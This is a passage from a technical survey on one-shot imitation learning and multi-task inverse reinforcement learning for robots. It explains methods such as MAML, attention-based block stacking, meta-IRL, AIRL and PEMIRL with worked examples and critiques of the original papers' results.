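*Behaviour foundation models* are more similar to the 2013 method. They learn the *successor measure*, which is how much discounted time a policy will spend in each state. Multiplying those times by the features gives the feature expectations, and multiplying them by any reward gives the value. A library of such measures is therefore useful for rewards that are not linear in a few chosen features. *Successor Feature Sets* (2021) had already used feature matching to motivate a representation that covers many policies at once.

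*When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (2026) describes how such a model imitates an expert. Pre-training on recorded data produces a continuous family of policies, each with its own vector z, and the learner looks for the z whose policy acts most like the demonstrations. This replaces the search for mixture weights and needs no further practice in the environment. The family can include behaviour that no earlier expert showed, provided the recorded data cover it. But successor measures, like feature expectations, depend on the transition probabilities, so a larger library of policies still depends on shared dynamics.

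## One-shot imitation learning

In one-shot imitation learning, a single neural network can replace a library of stored policies. It takes a demonstration as one of its inputs, so the same weights produce different behaviour for different demonstrations. After training on many tasks, the network needs only one demonstration of a new task.

Two systems established the approach. *One-Shot Imitation Learning* (Duan, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) presents a network that stacks blocks by comparing the current scene with a recorded one. *One-Shot Visual Imitation Learning via Meta-Learning* (Finn, Yu and colleagues, 2017) describes a network trained on camera images to adapt to a new task through a small change to its weights, computed from one demonstration.

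IRL papers cite one-shot imitation as a form of transfer, but the systems of Duan and colleagues and Finn and colleagues do not infer a reward. Both use *behavioural cloning*, which trains a policy to predict the expert's recorded actions. *Multi-task Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) mentions one-shot imitation as a way to learn new tasks quickly, and correctly classes the method of Duan and colleagues as behavioural cloning. Duan and colleagues write that earlier work on cloning and IRL considered each skill separately, which overlooks the multi-task IRL methods of 2011 to 2013.

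### Stacking blocks from a recording

Duan and colleagues controlled a simulated robot arm with seven joints. Each task is a layout of towers built from 2 to 10 blocks. For example, *ab cd* means block a is on b and block c is on d. The policy has the form π(a|o,d), where o is the current observation and d is a whole demonstration of the same layout from different starting positions. The observation contains each block's position relative to the gripper and whether the gripper is open.

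Training repeats three steps:

1. Pick a task and two of its demonstrations, d and d′.
2. Give the network all of d and a single observation from d′.
3. Adjust the weights so that the output moves closer to the expert's action at that point in d′.

The blocks start in different places in d and d′, so replaying the movements from d would fail. To predict the actions in d′, the network must extract the layout from d. Pairing also makes good use of the data, since 1,000 demonstrations of a task give almost a million ordered pairs. *Scalable Multi-Task Imitation Learning with Autonomous Improvement* (2020) writes the full training loss as a sum over all tasks and all such pairs.

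If the penalty is squared error, the best possible output is an average over the tasks t that the demonstration might show:

best output = Σₜ P(t|o,d) E[a|o,t]

Suppose a demonstration fits two tasks equally well, one that requires moving 1 cm to the left and one that requires moving 1 cm to the right. The best output is then to stay still. If the task that requires moving right has a probability of 0.9, the best output is to move 0.8 cm to the right. These probabilities depend on how common each task was in training, so the training tasks act as a prior, as does the population that Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf estimate, but the network never represents this prior explicitly.

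### What the attention parts do

A demonstration can last thousands of time steps, so the network discards 95% of them at random. For each remaining step, a *demonstration network* computes a vector for each block that also reflects the positions of the other blocks. It uses only the observed positions, not the demonstrator's actions.

A *context network* then determines what to do next using *soft attention*, which gives each item a score, turns the scores into weights as a Boltzmann policy with β = 1 turns Q-values into probabilities, and returns the weighted average of the items' contents. For example, suppose three blocks lie 10, 30 and 50 cm along a table and have scores of 4, 1 and 0. Their weights are 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02, and the weighted average position is 11.6 cm, which might be far enough off to miss the block at 10 cm. If training raises the top score to 8, the average is 10.03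 cm. The output has the same size for any number of blocks.

The context network uses soft attention on the demonstration to find the moment that matches the current scene. That moment shows which block to move and where. The network then uses soft attention on the current scene to locate the relevant blocks. Its output is always a list of 14 numbers, regardless of how many blocks are on the table. A small *manipulation network* turns this list into an action.

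The network's attention weights fit this description, although nothing in training forces it to work this way. In one run with six stacking operations, Duan and colleagues found about six stretches of the demonstration with high weights. The network mostly attended to one block at a time, which makes sense because the gripper goes to one block to pick it up and to another to put it down.

The attention design was important for generalisation. In a simpler test, a point-shaped robot was given a demonstration and had to move to one of ten landmarks. A recurrent network without attention succeeded in 92% of trials in situations from training but only 50.5% in new ones. With attention over the landmarks, success in new situations rose to 86%, and an attention network given only the demonstration's final state succeeded every time.

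### As good as its demonstrator

Duan and colleagues trained the stacking network on 140 tasks with 1,000 demonstrations each, all produced by a hand-written program. They tested it on 43 other tasks, with 100 starting configurations per task. The network in the table was trained with *DAgger*, in which the expert also labels states that the learner reaches by itself. Plain behavioural cloning did about as well, as long as the demonstrations contained some noise.

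| Stacking operations | Hand-written program | Network, whole demonstration | Network, final state only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.8% | 94.9% | 94.1% |
| 4 | 77.6% | 77.0% | 75.8% |
| 5 | 65.9% | 65.9% | 51.9% |
| 6 | 49.4% | 50.6% | 35.9% |
| 7 | 46.5% | 36.5% | 32.0% |
| 8 | 29.0% | 18.0% | 20.0% |

The network performs as well as the program it copies on tasks with up to six operations. The final state always identifies the task, but the whole demonstration also shows the order in which to stack the blocks, which seems to help on tasks with five or more operations.

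On long tasks, the network failed mostly because it mishandled the blocks, and rarely because it misunderstood the demonstration. Across the training and test tasks with eight operations, it made an irrecoverable mistake in handling the blocks, such as knocking one off the table, in 62.4% of runs, but built an incompatible layout in only 2.4%. The network had learned these mistakes along with its skill from the program, which failed in this way about as often.

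The network generalises to new tasks partly because its design treats all blocks alike. After training on the tower *abcd*, it also built the other 23 orderings of those blocks, with success rates of 82% to 95%. The researchers did not count reorderings as new tasks, so the layouts in the 43 test tasks differ in more than the names of the blocks.

### Learning from one gradient step

Finn and colleagues instead change the policy's weights for each new task. They look for initial weights from which the policy can learn a task in one or a few updates. With ordinary training, the policy would need many updates on the single demonstration and would probably memorise it.

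This idea comes from *model-agnostic meta-learning* (MAML), introduced in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017). For each training task i, the learner takes two demonstrations, A and B. It first updates the weights θ using A:

θᵢ′ = θ − α ∇L(θ; Aᵢ)

Here L is the squared difference between the policy's actions and the recorded ones, and α is the step size. The learner then measures how well the updated weights predict the actions in B, and changes the original weights to minimise the sum over tasks:

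minimise over θ:  Σᵢ L(θᵢ′; Bᵢ)

The loss depends on θ through the update on A, so computing its gradient means differentiating through another gradient. For a new task, the learner only needs to run the update on one demonstration.

A policy with two weights, u and v, shows what meta-training can achieve. Its action is the product uv, and the correct action c is +1 in some tasks and −1 in others. With v = 0, the action is 0 and the squared-error loss is 1 in every task, whatever u is. But u determines how far one update moves the action. The gradient for v is −2uc, so with a learning rate of α = 0.02, v becomes 0.04uc. The gradient for u is zero, so u does not change and the new action is 0.04u²c. With u = 1, the action moves only 4% of the way to c and the loss is still 0.92. With u = 5, the new action is exactly c. Ordinary training minimizes the loss before the update, which is the same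 for both values of u. Meta-training minimizes the loss after the update, so it favors u = 5.

Finn and colleagues added a similar product to their network: a vector of adjustable numbers times a matrix of weights. This product gives meta-training more control over how far one update shifts a layer's output, and it made learning much more stable.

### Learning from video without actions

Often the only recording of a new task is a video, with no record of the motor commands. The update on A then has no actions to compare with. Finn and colleagues replaced the loss in this update with a learned one:

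L* = Σₜ ‖W yₜ + b‖²

Here yₜ is the output of the last hidden layer for video frame t, and W and b are learned along with the other weights. This loss does not use the demonstrator's actions. Reducing it helps only because meta-training has set W and b so that the update on A improves the predictions on B. Meta-training still needs the recorded actions in B, so actions can be left out only when demonstrating a new task. After the update, the policy uses a separate final layer to produce its actions.

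(In Yu, Finn and colleagues (2018), in *One-Shot Imitation from Observing Humans via Domain-Adaptive Meta-Learning*, the robot learns from a video of a person.)

### Pushing and placing unfamiliar objects

Finn and colleagues tested their method on a simulated pushing task with a torque-controlled, seven-joint arm. The robot had to push one of two objects to a target after seeing a demonstration with the same object in a different scene. They used 105 object shapes and up to 9,200 demonstrations for training, and 11 new shapes for testing. Over 74 test tasks with six trials each, their method succeeded 85.8% of the time, compared with 78.4% for a recurrent network that takes the demonstration as input.

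Meta-learning's advantage over the recurrent network was larger when the demonstration contained less information. Given video without actions, meta-learning succeeded in 66.4% of trials and the recurrent network in 34.2%. A network that saw only the last image of the demonstration succeeded in 57.0%, more than the recurrent network did with the whole video.

The placing experiment used a real PR2 robot, with the linear and angular velocities of its gripper as actions. The robot held an object and had to put it in one of three containers, as shown in a demonstration with the containers in other positions. People had recorded 1,293 demonstrations by remote control, and the researchers kept about 100 of them for validation. With new objects, the robot chose the correct container and placed the object successfully in 90% of trials, or 68.33% when it had only video. The paper describes 72 trials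 on 18 tasks, but 68.33% is 41 out of 60 and matches no whole number out of 72, so there may have been fewer trials. The program opened the gripper at the end of each trial, so the robot had to learn where to carry the object but not when to let go.

The recurrent network succeeded in 25% of placing trials, no better than choosing a container at random. Finn and colleagues compared their method with this simpler version of the block-stacking system because the full attention design needs a list of object positions and so could not be used with camera images. The result therefore does not show that meta-learning beats the full system.

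### The cost of needing only one demonstration

| Experiment | Training tasks or objects | Training demonstrations | Test tasks | Success with one demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block stacking, Duan and colleagues | 140 tasks | 140,000 | 43 | 95% for two operations, 18% for eight |
| Pushing, Finn and colleagues | 105 object shapes | 9,200 | 74 | 85.8% |
| Placing, Finn and colleagues | About 100 objects | 1,293 | 18 | 90% |

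For placing, the researchers arranged each set of one held object and three containers in eight random ways, so the 1,293 demonstrations cover about 160 sets.

If learning a task separately takes n demonstrations, one-shot learning saves n − 1 for each new task, so it breaks even on the N demonstrations used in training after N/(n − 1) new tasks. *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day* (Dreczkowski, Vitiello et al., 2025) puts the average for several large behavioural cloning systems at 175 to 250 demonstrations per task. With n = 250, the break-even point is about 560 new tasks for block stacking, 37 for pushing and 5 for placing. These figures are rough, because a policy for a single block layout might need far fewer than 250 demonstrations.

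The effort per demonstration also varies. A program can produce 140,000 demonstrations automatically, while people had to record the 1,293 for placing. For pushing, Finn and colleagues trained a separate expert policy for each task by reinforcement learning, which needs a reward function for every task. Before training began, someone therefore had to specify rewards and solve environments, which is much of the work that IRL is supposed to avoid.

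### What copying saves and what it loses

The main advantage is that a new task needs no inner loop. The block-stacking network computes each action directly from the demonstration and the current scene, and the placing policy needs five gradient updates on one demonstration. Neither method needs the transition probabilities or a simulator at this point. Finn and colleagues note that IRL can also reduce the number of demonstrations, but it needs extra robot experience to optimise the inferred reward. On a seven-joint arm with camera images, collecting that experience for every new task could take much longer than recording a demonstration.

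One-shot imitation also relaxes the assumption that tasks share a state space. An observation has 8 numbers when there are two blocks and 32 when there are ten, and the attention design can handle either, whereas the Dirichlet prior of Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf works for only one fixed set of states. The states must still be lists of the same kinds of objects, and the robot must have the same actions in every task.

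The disadvantage is that the learner cannot plan again when the environment changes. A network trained only to copy experts on puddle grids where every move succeeds has not learned to keep further from the puddles on a slippery grid. A learner that had inferred the puddle weight could compute a new policy for the slippery grid if it knew the new transition probabilities and had estimated the weight well enough.

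Copying can handle changes in dynamics that occur in the training tasks. The objects in the pushing experiment differed in mass and friction, and the demonstrations contained clues to both. Finn and colleagues think this explains why the network that saw only the final image did poorly. A network trained on grids with different amounts of slipping might learn to infer the slipperiness from a demonstration and adjust how far it stays from puddles. This would still work only if the new demonstration came from a grid as slippery as the one the network has to navigate.

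A copying network also has no measure of how good an action is, so it has no basis for improving on its expert. The stacking network repeated the program's handling mistakes, whereas Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis's single-task sampler outperformed its demonstrator.

### Can the tasks arrive one at a time?

One-shot systems are often criticised for needing a large task batch. *POIL* (2026) repeats this criticism for both meta-learned and in-context methods, arguing that their ability to generalise comes from large sets of recordings with actions, which are expensive to collect and limit what the policy can do. The figures for block stacking support this, but the placing experiment shows that about 1,300 demonstrations can be enough when the tasks are very similar. Finn and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks vary little apart from the objects.

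The other criticism, that these systems cannot take tasks in sequence, is true only in the sense that they do not learn from new tasks. A trained network can handle any number of new tasks one after another, but the weights of the stacking network stay fixed, and the meta-learned policy starts every task from the same θ, so the fiftieth new task is as difficult as the first. By contrast, Mendez and colleagues designed their lifelong IRL method to use each new task to improve later learning.

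Both training losses are sums over tasks, so it would be easy to add a term for each new task and continue training the network. However, each term needs two demonstrations of the same task, so a single demonstration from a user is not enough. If the learner used the same recording as both A and B, it could succeed by memorising the movements. Even with a second demonstration, training on the new task alone could damage what the network had learned before, so the researchers would probably have to keep the old demonstrations and mix them in.

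Behavioural cloning can also learn tasks in sequence. *LIBERO* (2023), a benchmark for lifelong robot learning, gives a single policy a small set of demonstrations for each task in turn and limits access to data from earlier tasks. It assumes that all tasks share their states, actions, dynamics and time limit. Unlike one-shot imitation, it does not require the policy to learn a new task from a single demonstration.

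### Training on invented tasks

Much recent work uses *in-context imitation*, which keeps the network's weights fixed and supplies the new demonstration as input. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) names one-shot imitation and meta-reinforcement learning as its two historical roots. *In-Context Imitation Learning via Next-Token Prediction* (2024) introduced such a system for a Franka arm. A *transformer*, the kind of network used in language models, receives demonstrations recorded by remote control and predicts the robot's next actions.

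The training method has changed little since 2017. In *A Hierarchical Spatiotemporal Action Tokenizer for In-Context Imitation Learning in Robotics* (2026), the transformer still receives a full demonstration and learns to predict the expert's actions outside that demonstration. A larger network still needs a batch of tasks, so several groups have looked for easier ways to obtain one.

*Instant Policy* (Vosylius and Johns, 2024) generates the batch automatically. Its program puts random objects in a simulated scene, picks random points on or near them, and moves a virtual gripper from point to point, sometimes attaching an object to it. It then moves the objects and repeats the sequence, which gives several demonstrations of one invented task. The network receives all but one of these and learns to predict the actions in the remaining one. The movements do not have to be useful, or even physically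 possible for a real robot, because the network only needs to learn how a demonstration relates to the correct actions.

This means that training needs no human demonstrations, although the network can also use real recordings if they are available. A new task requires one or two demonstrations. The actions are changes in the gripper's position and orientation, plus a command to open or close it. The method succeeded more often than other methods trained on the same data, and it improved as the program generated more tasks. The coverage problem remains in a different form, because the generated tasks have to resemble the real ones closely enough. Vosylius and Johns deliberately generate more movements that resemble grasping or picking up and placing.

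*ContextFlow* (2026) has a data set for the ALOHA robot with 1,318 real recordings of 25 task configurations, some for one arm and some for two. That is less than 1% of the number of recordings in the 2017 block-stacking experiment, though about the same as in the placing experiment, which had much simpler tasks. The system matched large models that were given extra training for each task, even on configurations it had not seen. A new configuration may be a smaller change than a new task, so this result does not show how far the method can generalise.

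*Keypoint Action Tokens Enable In-Context Imitation Learning in Robotics* (2024) uses an existing transformer that was never trained on robot tasks. It converts the positions of key points on objects and the robot's movements into sequences that the transformer can process. Given a few demonstrations, the transformer continues the pattern for a new scene and outputs a path for the gripper, with no change to its weights.

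One demonstration may not be enough for this approach. *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (2026) cites a result from the same year in which single demonstrations brought no overall gain when a language model controlled a robot directly. The paper argues that a robot that makes tens or hundreds of decisions also needs to receive the right part of the demonstration at the right time. Duan and colleagues had already built a similar selection into their network, using attention over time steps.

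### A thousand tasks with one demonstration each

Dreczkowski and colleagues dispense with training a policy at all. Their system, MT3, stores one recording per task and handles a request in three steps:

1. Find the recordings of the requested skill, and choose the one whose object has the most similar shape and position.
2. Estimate how the object's position differs from the recording, and move the gripper to the corresponding starting point.
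3. Replay the recorded gripper velocities.

The system uses learned models to recognise and compare objects, but it does not need a batch of tasks to learn how to act, so adding a task only requires adding a recording.

A person demonstrated 1,000 tasks to a Sawyer arm in 17 hours, or about one a minute. MT3 succeeded in 78.25% of 2,000 trials, two per task, and in 68% of trials on 100 further tasks with objects it had no recordings of. A conventional system that needs 175 to 250 demonstrations per task would have needed at least 175,000 to learn as many tasks.

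In a smaller experiment with 12 tasks, MT3 did better with three demonstrations per task than any other method did with 50. The other methods included a single behavioural cloning policy and mixed methods that used replay for only part of the movement.

MT3 addresses both criticisms, but it transfers much less between tasks. It cannot combine two recordings, so it replays one of them even when the correct movement lies halfway between the two. When Dreczkowski and colleagues spread 150 demonstrations over more tasks, MT3 did better on new objects, because it was more likely to have a recording of a similar one. It did worse on the objects it had recordings of, while the cloning policy improved on both. With 150 demonstrations of 50 tasks, the cloning policy did about as well as with 600 demonstrations of 12 tasks, which suggests it was learning something the tasks had in common. The researchers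 expect cloning to overtake replay when there is enough data.

Replay also cannot react to problems partway through a movement. It often failed at folding cloth and at inserting a plug with millimetre precision. *HOST* (2026) adds that the robot has to hold each tool the same way as in the demonstration, and describes learning new skills from a single video as an open problem.

Other systems use practice to make up for missing demonstrations. In *SAIL* (2026), a model that handles both images and text proposes a complete gripper path, receives feedback on the result and tries again. *ReGIL* (Zhang, Verdoja and colleagues, 2026) starts from one demonstration and rewards the robot for staying close to the matching part of the recording. With less than an hour of practice, the robot succeeded in more than 75% of trials on three real tasks. This reward measures similarity to one recorded movement,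 so it would not guide the robot if the task called for a different one.

### When the same actions fit different aims

A network can do well on new tasks without using the demonstration correctly, for example when the scene allows only one sensible action. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend changing only the demonstration and checking whether the behaviour changes in the right way. The placing experiment comes close to this test, because a robot that ignored the demonstration would choose the correct container only a third of the time.

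Even a network that passes this test can get the demonstrator's aim wrong. In a cluttered scene, the same actions may fit several aims, as noted in an ICLR 2026 paper on visual reasoning for in-context imitation. Suppose a person puts a cup in the left of two boxes, which is also the empty one. If the next scene has a full box on the left and an empty one on the right, the demonstration does not show which to choose. A one-shot network will follow whichever rule was more common in its training tasks. Inferring a reward would not remove the ambiguity, but the learner could then represent both aims explicitly and compare them when it receives another demonstration.

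## Inferring a reward from one demonstration after training on many tasks

A single demonstration, like the one with the cup and the two boxes, can fit several aims, so a learner has to get the information it needs to infer a reward from other tasks. Bayesian multitask IRL does this by estimating a population of rewards, which takes too much computation for all but small environments. From 2017 on, researchers tried sharing simpler things between tasks: a common reward, a common starting point for training, or a network that maps the demonstration to a short description of the task.

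### Pulling each reward towards the mean

Gleave and Habryka (2018), in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the common reward. They start from *maximum causal entropy* IRL, a 2010 revision of the maximum entropy method that handles chance better. In the original trajectory model, a path becomes more probable as its reward grows, even if the expert only got that reward by luck. Suppose a safe move earns 1, and a gamble earns 3 or −3 with equal probability. The model weights the safe move by e¹, or 2.7, and the gamble by ½e³ + ½e⁻³, or 10.1, so it predicts that the expert gambles 79% of the time, although the gamble earns less on average.

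The causal version lets an action depend only on what has already happened:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σ_b exp Q(s,b)

The safe move now has a Q-value of 1 and the gamble a Q-value of 0, so the expert gambles 27% of the time. This is a Boltzmann policy with β = 1, except that the Q-values are calculated for an expert who keeps acting with the same randomness later.

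Each task i has its own reward weights θᵢ, and every demonstration carries a task label. For each task, the learner maximises

log P(demonstrations of task i | θᵢ) − (λ/2) ‖θᵢ − θ̄‖²

where θ̄ is the current average of the weights over all tasks, and λ sets the strength of the pull. The gradient is the usual difference in feature counts with one extra term:

(expert's feature counts) − (learner's expected feature counts) − λ(θᵢ − θ̄)

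The paper prints the penalty with a plus sign, but the gradient it gives corresponds to a minus sign. In Bayesian terms, the penalty is a normal prior centred on the mean reward, with variance 1/λ.

Suppose two tasks each involve a fork with a wet branch and a dry one. The wet branch has reward θ and the dry one has reward 0, so a walker takes the wet branch with probability 1/(1 + exp(−θ)). Task 1 has many demonstrations, and 20% of them take the wet branch, so fitting θ₁ to these demonstrations alone gives −1.39. Task 2 has one demonstration, which takes the dry branch, so fitting θ₂ to it alone would push θ₂ down without limit.

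With λ = 0.1 and current weights of −1.4 and −5, the mean is −3.2. For task 2, the difference in counts is only −0.007, while the pull toward the mean is −0.1 × (−5 + 3.2) = +0.18, so θ₂ rises. The two terms cancel for both tasks when θ₁ is −1.77 and θ₂ is −2.86. The learner then expects the second walker to take the wet branch about 5% of the time, which is more sensible than concluding from one walk that the walker never takes it.

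But the estimate for task 1 has become worse. Its predicted rate of wet walks has fallen from 20% to 15%, and the drop would be the same with any number of demonstrations. The printed gradient uses average feature counts, so a thousand demonstrations weigh no more against the penalty than one does. The paper's likelihood, however, is a sum over demonstrations. With a summed gradient and 1,000 demonstrations of task 1, the weights would settle at −1.39 and −2.68. Task 2 would still benefit, with almost no loss of accuracy on task 1.

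### One or two walks through a gridworld

Gleave and Habryka tested the penalty on a 9 × 9 grid with walls and five kinds of cell: dirt, grass, lava, gold and silver. Moves went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and sideways otherwise. The three reward functions assigned the same values to dirt, grass and lava, but one rewarded silver, another gold, and the third both. The learner received between 1 and 100 demonstrations of one task and 1,000 of each of the other two. It had no feature map, so it had to learn a separate reward for every cell.

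The learner found a near-optimal policy in all five runs with two demonstrations, and in the best run it needed only one. Single-task IRL needed at least 50 demonstrations even in its best run, and several runs still earned a negative total reward after 100. The paper claims that single-task IRL needs hundreds of demonstrations, which is plausible but goes slightly beyond these results because the experiment stopped at 100.

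One walk can be enough because the mean fills in the cells that the walk never visits. The learner already knows from the other tasks which cells contain lava, so the walk mainly has to show whether this expert goes for gold or silver. Without any demonstration of the silver task, the learner failed, since it could only fall back on the other two experts, who both like gold. Fitting one reward to all the demonstrations worked only for the expert who liked both metals.

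The experiment favours the method in several ways. The two supporting tasks differ very little from the target, and they come with 2,000 demonstrations. Gleave and Habryka also used the best of three values of λ that they had tried on this same grid. With a λ ten times smaller or larger, results varied more between runs, although all three values gave near-optimal policies after 20 demonstrations. And because the penalty acts on each cell separately, the lava has to be in the same cells in every task. With a feature map, the same penalty would let the tasks share a weight for lava wherever it appears.

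### When the reward is a neural network

For harder problems, the reward is usually a neural network, and the penalty works less well. Gleave and Habryka point out that a small change in some weights can alter the reward a great deal, while a large change in others hardly affects it. Pulling the weights of two networks together therefore may not make their rewards more alike.

A method published a year earlier avoids this problem by comparing the rewards themselves. Li and Burdick (2017), in *Meta Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Maximum Reward Sharing for Human Motion Analysis*, assume that each demonstrator has a baseline reward r_b(s), which changes only slightly from task to task. The learner minimises

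Σᵢ [ (IRL loss for task i) + D(rᵢ, r_b) ]

where D measures how far the task's reward is from the baseline, state by state. Of the four measures they tried, the *Huber loss* worked best on average. It grows with the square of a difference up to 1 and only linearly after that. A difference of 10 in a single state costs 9.5, and a difference of 1 in each of ten states costs 5. With half the squared difference, as in Gleave and Habryka's penalty, the costs would be 50 and 5. The Huber loss therefore suits tasks that differ a lot in a few places, such as the goal.

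Li and Burdick simulated path planning on hilly terrain, with up to 16 tasks and up to 10 demonstrations of each. Sharing information across tasks made the learned rewards correlate better with the true ones. But the learner fitted all the tasks together, so the experiment did not test it on a new task after training. They also applied the method to the movements of patients with spinal cord injuries, where the results were weak. Correlations between the recovered reward and an ideal one ranged from −0.39 to 0.50, and many were negative.

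*Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent support for the idea of a stable baseline. In it, one cost function could accurately predict reaching movements across different people and postures, but its weights had to vary over the course of the movement, and the test covered only one standard reaching task.

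In *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018) instead share the reward network's initial weights across tasks. Their method, MandRIL, applies gradient-based meta-learning to maximum entropy IRL, so that a few gradient steps adapt the network to a new task. Since the final weights stay near the initial ones, the initial weights act roughly like a prior.

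Every gradient step includes the inner loop, and training must also calculate how the expert's expected visits to each state would change with the reward. MandRIL therefore needs a finite set of states and known dynamics. But the reward network takes only an image of what the agent sees as input, so it can be used in a house with a different layout.

Xu and colleagues trained it on 1,004 tasks in simulated houses and then gave it five demonstrations of each new task. The agent had to reach an object or place in the navigation tasks, and pick up an object and take it somewhere else in the fetching tasks. The table shows success rates.

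| Method | Fetching, training houses | Navigation, training houses | Fetching, new houses | Navigation, new houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.4% | 8.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% |
| Reward network trained from scratch | 42.4% | 87.9% | 48.1% | 89.9% |
| Ordinary pre-training on all tasks | 37.3% | 83.7% | 38.3% | 89.7% |
| MandRIL | 52.3% | 90.7% | 56.3% | 91.0% |

Meta-training added 8 to 10 percentage points for fetching and 1 to 3 for navigation. Ordinary pre-training, which optimizes the weights for average performance across tasks, did worse than training from scratch. Training from scratch does well because IRL plans over the whole house for each candidate reward, so the network processes every view in the house, an average of about 2,258 images.

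In a simpler world of image tiles, Xu and colleagues rearranged the objects after the demonstrations so that memorising the path would not help. MandRIL did better than the other methods with fewer than ten demonstrations, but training from scratch caught up at about 20.

### Where adversarial IRL broke down

Gleave and Habryka wanted a method that did not need to know the dynamics, so they turned to adversarial IRL (AIRL), the method on which MSRD and FLAIR are built. AIRL only needs to run its policy in the environment or a simulator. The policy's reward for an action is log D − log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's probability that the action came from the expert. With AIRL's formula for D, this simplifies to

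f(s,a) − log π(a|s)

In the earlier example, exp(f) was 0.6 and the policy took the action with probability 0.2, so the reward is log 3, or 1.10. This positive reward trains the policy to take the action more often, until its probability reaches 0.6 and the reward falls to zero. D is then one half, which means the discriminator can no longer distinguish the policy's actions from the demonstrated ones.

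When training ends in this way, f equals log π, so it may only describe how often the expert takes each action. Such a function can work for training the current policy but still work poorly for training a new one.

Gleave and Habryka combined AIRL with *Reptile*, which is similar to the meta-learning method that Xu and colleagues used but needs less computation. Their method, meta-AIRL, starts from shared initial weights, runs several steps of AIRL on one task, and then moves the initial weights part of the way towards the result. If a weight goes from 2 to 5 during those steps, a step size of 0.1 changes its initial value to 2.3. Meta-AIRL repeats this process for many tasks.

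The experiments use two versions of one problem, in which a car has to climb a mountain, although the paper's abstract refers to simulated robotics benchmarks. There is a mountain on each side with a flag at the top, and one flag gives a reward of 100 while the other gives −100. In the easier version, the good flag is always on the left in one task and always on the right in the other. AIRL by itself needed only a handful of demonstrations in this version, which left little for meta-learning to improve.

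In the harder version, the flags swap sides at random, and the task determines whether the red or the blue flag is good. AIRL could not reliably solve even a single task with 100 demonstrations. Meta-AIRL also failed, because Reptile depends on progress within each task.

Gleave and Habryka conclude that AIRL only works when the best behaviour takes one form. They suspect a link with *mode collapse*, a common fault in adversarial training where a network learns to produce only some of the kinds of example in its data. This is a reasonable guess, but the experiment does not isolate the cause, because the harder version also requires the reward network to learn how a flag's colour relates to its position, and it may have failed at that.

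They also found that when they trained a new policy on a reward AIRL had learned, it failed from most random starting points, even where AIRL's own policy had done well. One would expect this if f mostly described the old policy. This second fault is arguably more serious than the first, because the main reason to infer a reward instead of copying actions is to use it again.

### Reading the task from a demonstration

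Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*, address both faults with a method called PEMIRL. It adds a *context variable* m to AIRL, a short list of numbers that stands for the task. An inference network q(m|τ) reads a demonstration τ and estimates m, and both the reward and the policy take m as an input. Training repeats these steps:

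1. Draw some demonstrations, without task labels, and infer m for each.
2. Run the policy with each m and record what it does.
3. Adjust the inference and reward networks so that the inference network can recover m from this behaviour.
4. Train the discriminator to tell the demonstrations from the policy's behaviour, and train the policy to earn more reward.

Without step 3, the reward network could ignore m and learn an average of all the tasks. Step 3 increases the *mutual information* between m and the behaviour, which is how much knowing one tells you about the other, by raising the average of log q(m|τ) over the policy's own runs. Suppose two tasks, going left and going right, are equally common. If the reward ignores m, the inference network can do no better than give each task a probability of 0.5, so the average is log 0.5, or −0.69. If each m leads to its own kind of behaviour and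 the network gives the right m a probability of 0.95, the average rises to −0.05, which is possible only if the reward depends on m.

To keep the reward useful for new policies, Yu and colleagues adopt a formula from the original work on AIRL:

f = r(s,m) + γh(s′,m) − h(s,m)

The terms in h are potential-based shaping. They can encode guidance about individual steps, such as which way to go round a particular wall, so that r can describe the goal. The learner trains r and h together.

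On three of the four simulated problems, PEMIRL was trained on 100 tasks and tested on 30 others, with one demonstration each. When the dynamics stayed the same, inferring a reward made little difference. In a maze, the average return was −7.4 for PEMIRL's policy, −6.7 for a one-shot imitation network and −5.2 for the expert. PEMIRL and the imitation network were also close at pushing a mug.

The results changed when the researchers altered the environment after the demonstration. In the maze, they moved a barrier from the left to the right, so the demonstrated kind of route no longer worked. They also shortened and disabled the two front legs of a four-legged robot, the "ant", which then had to walk differently.

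| Method | Maze with moved barrier | Ant with disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot imitation policy | −28.6 | −27.9 |
| PEMIRL's existing policy | −28.9 | −46.8 |
| New policy trained on AIRL's reward | −29.1 | −76.2 |
| New policy trained on PEMIRL's reward | −9.0 | 152.6 |
| Expert | −5.4 | 331.2 |

The learned reward closed 84% of the gap between PEMIRL's existing policy and the expert in the maze, and 53% with the ant. This is good evidence that a reward inferred from one demonstration can remain useful when the dynamics change. There is no comparable evidence for the gridworld penalty.

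The two existing policies were not trained in the altered environment, while the new ones were trained there for millions of steps. Policies using AIRL's reward had the same opportunity to train, but that reward has no context variable, so it could not depend on which goal the demonstration showed. The failure of the other methods is therefore weak evidence about whether the shaping terms helped. The mutual-information term seems to matter, since removing it in a separate maze experiment lowered the return from −14.1 to −39.2. The ant is also a weak test of new tasks, because it has only two, walking forwards and backwards.

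PEMIRL needs only one demonstration, but it still needs the inner loop of training a policy on the inferred reward. This took 5.4 million steps in the altered maze and 18 million with the disabled ant, compared with 4 million and 15 million using the true reward. The inferred reward was thus only somewhat harder to learn from, and most of the training steps would have been needed even with the true reward.

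These results also fit Gleave and Habryka's diagnosis. Ordinary AIRL, trained on all the maze tasks at once, had a return of −18.2 even with the barrier in its usual place. Once m fixes the goal, there is more or less one best way to behave, and AIRL's method works. Yu and colleagues did not test the mountain car, where the good flag changes sides within a single task, so a context variable for the task might not be enough.

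### Conditioning the policy on demonstrations

*SMILe* (Seyed Ghasemipour, Gu and Zemel, 2019) also gives demonstrations to an adversarial learner as input. A single encoder summarises them for both the discriminator and the policy. Training the discriminator also trains the encoder, and the policy learns to use its summaries. Given one or more demonstrations of a new task, the policy acts without further training.

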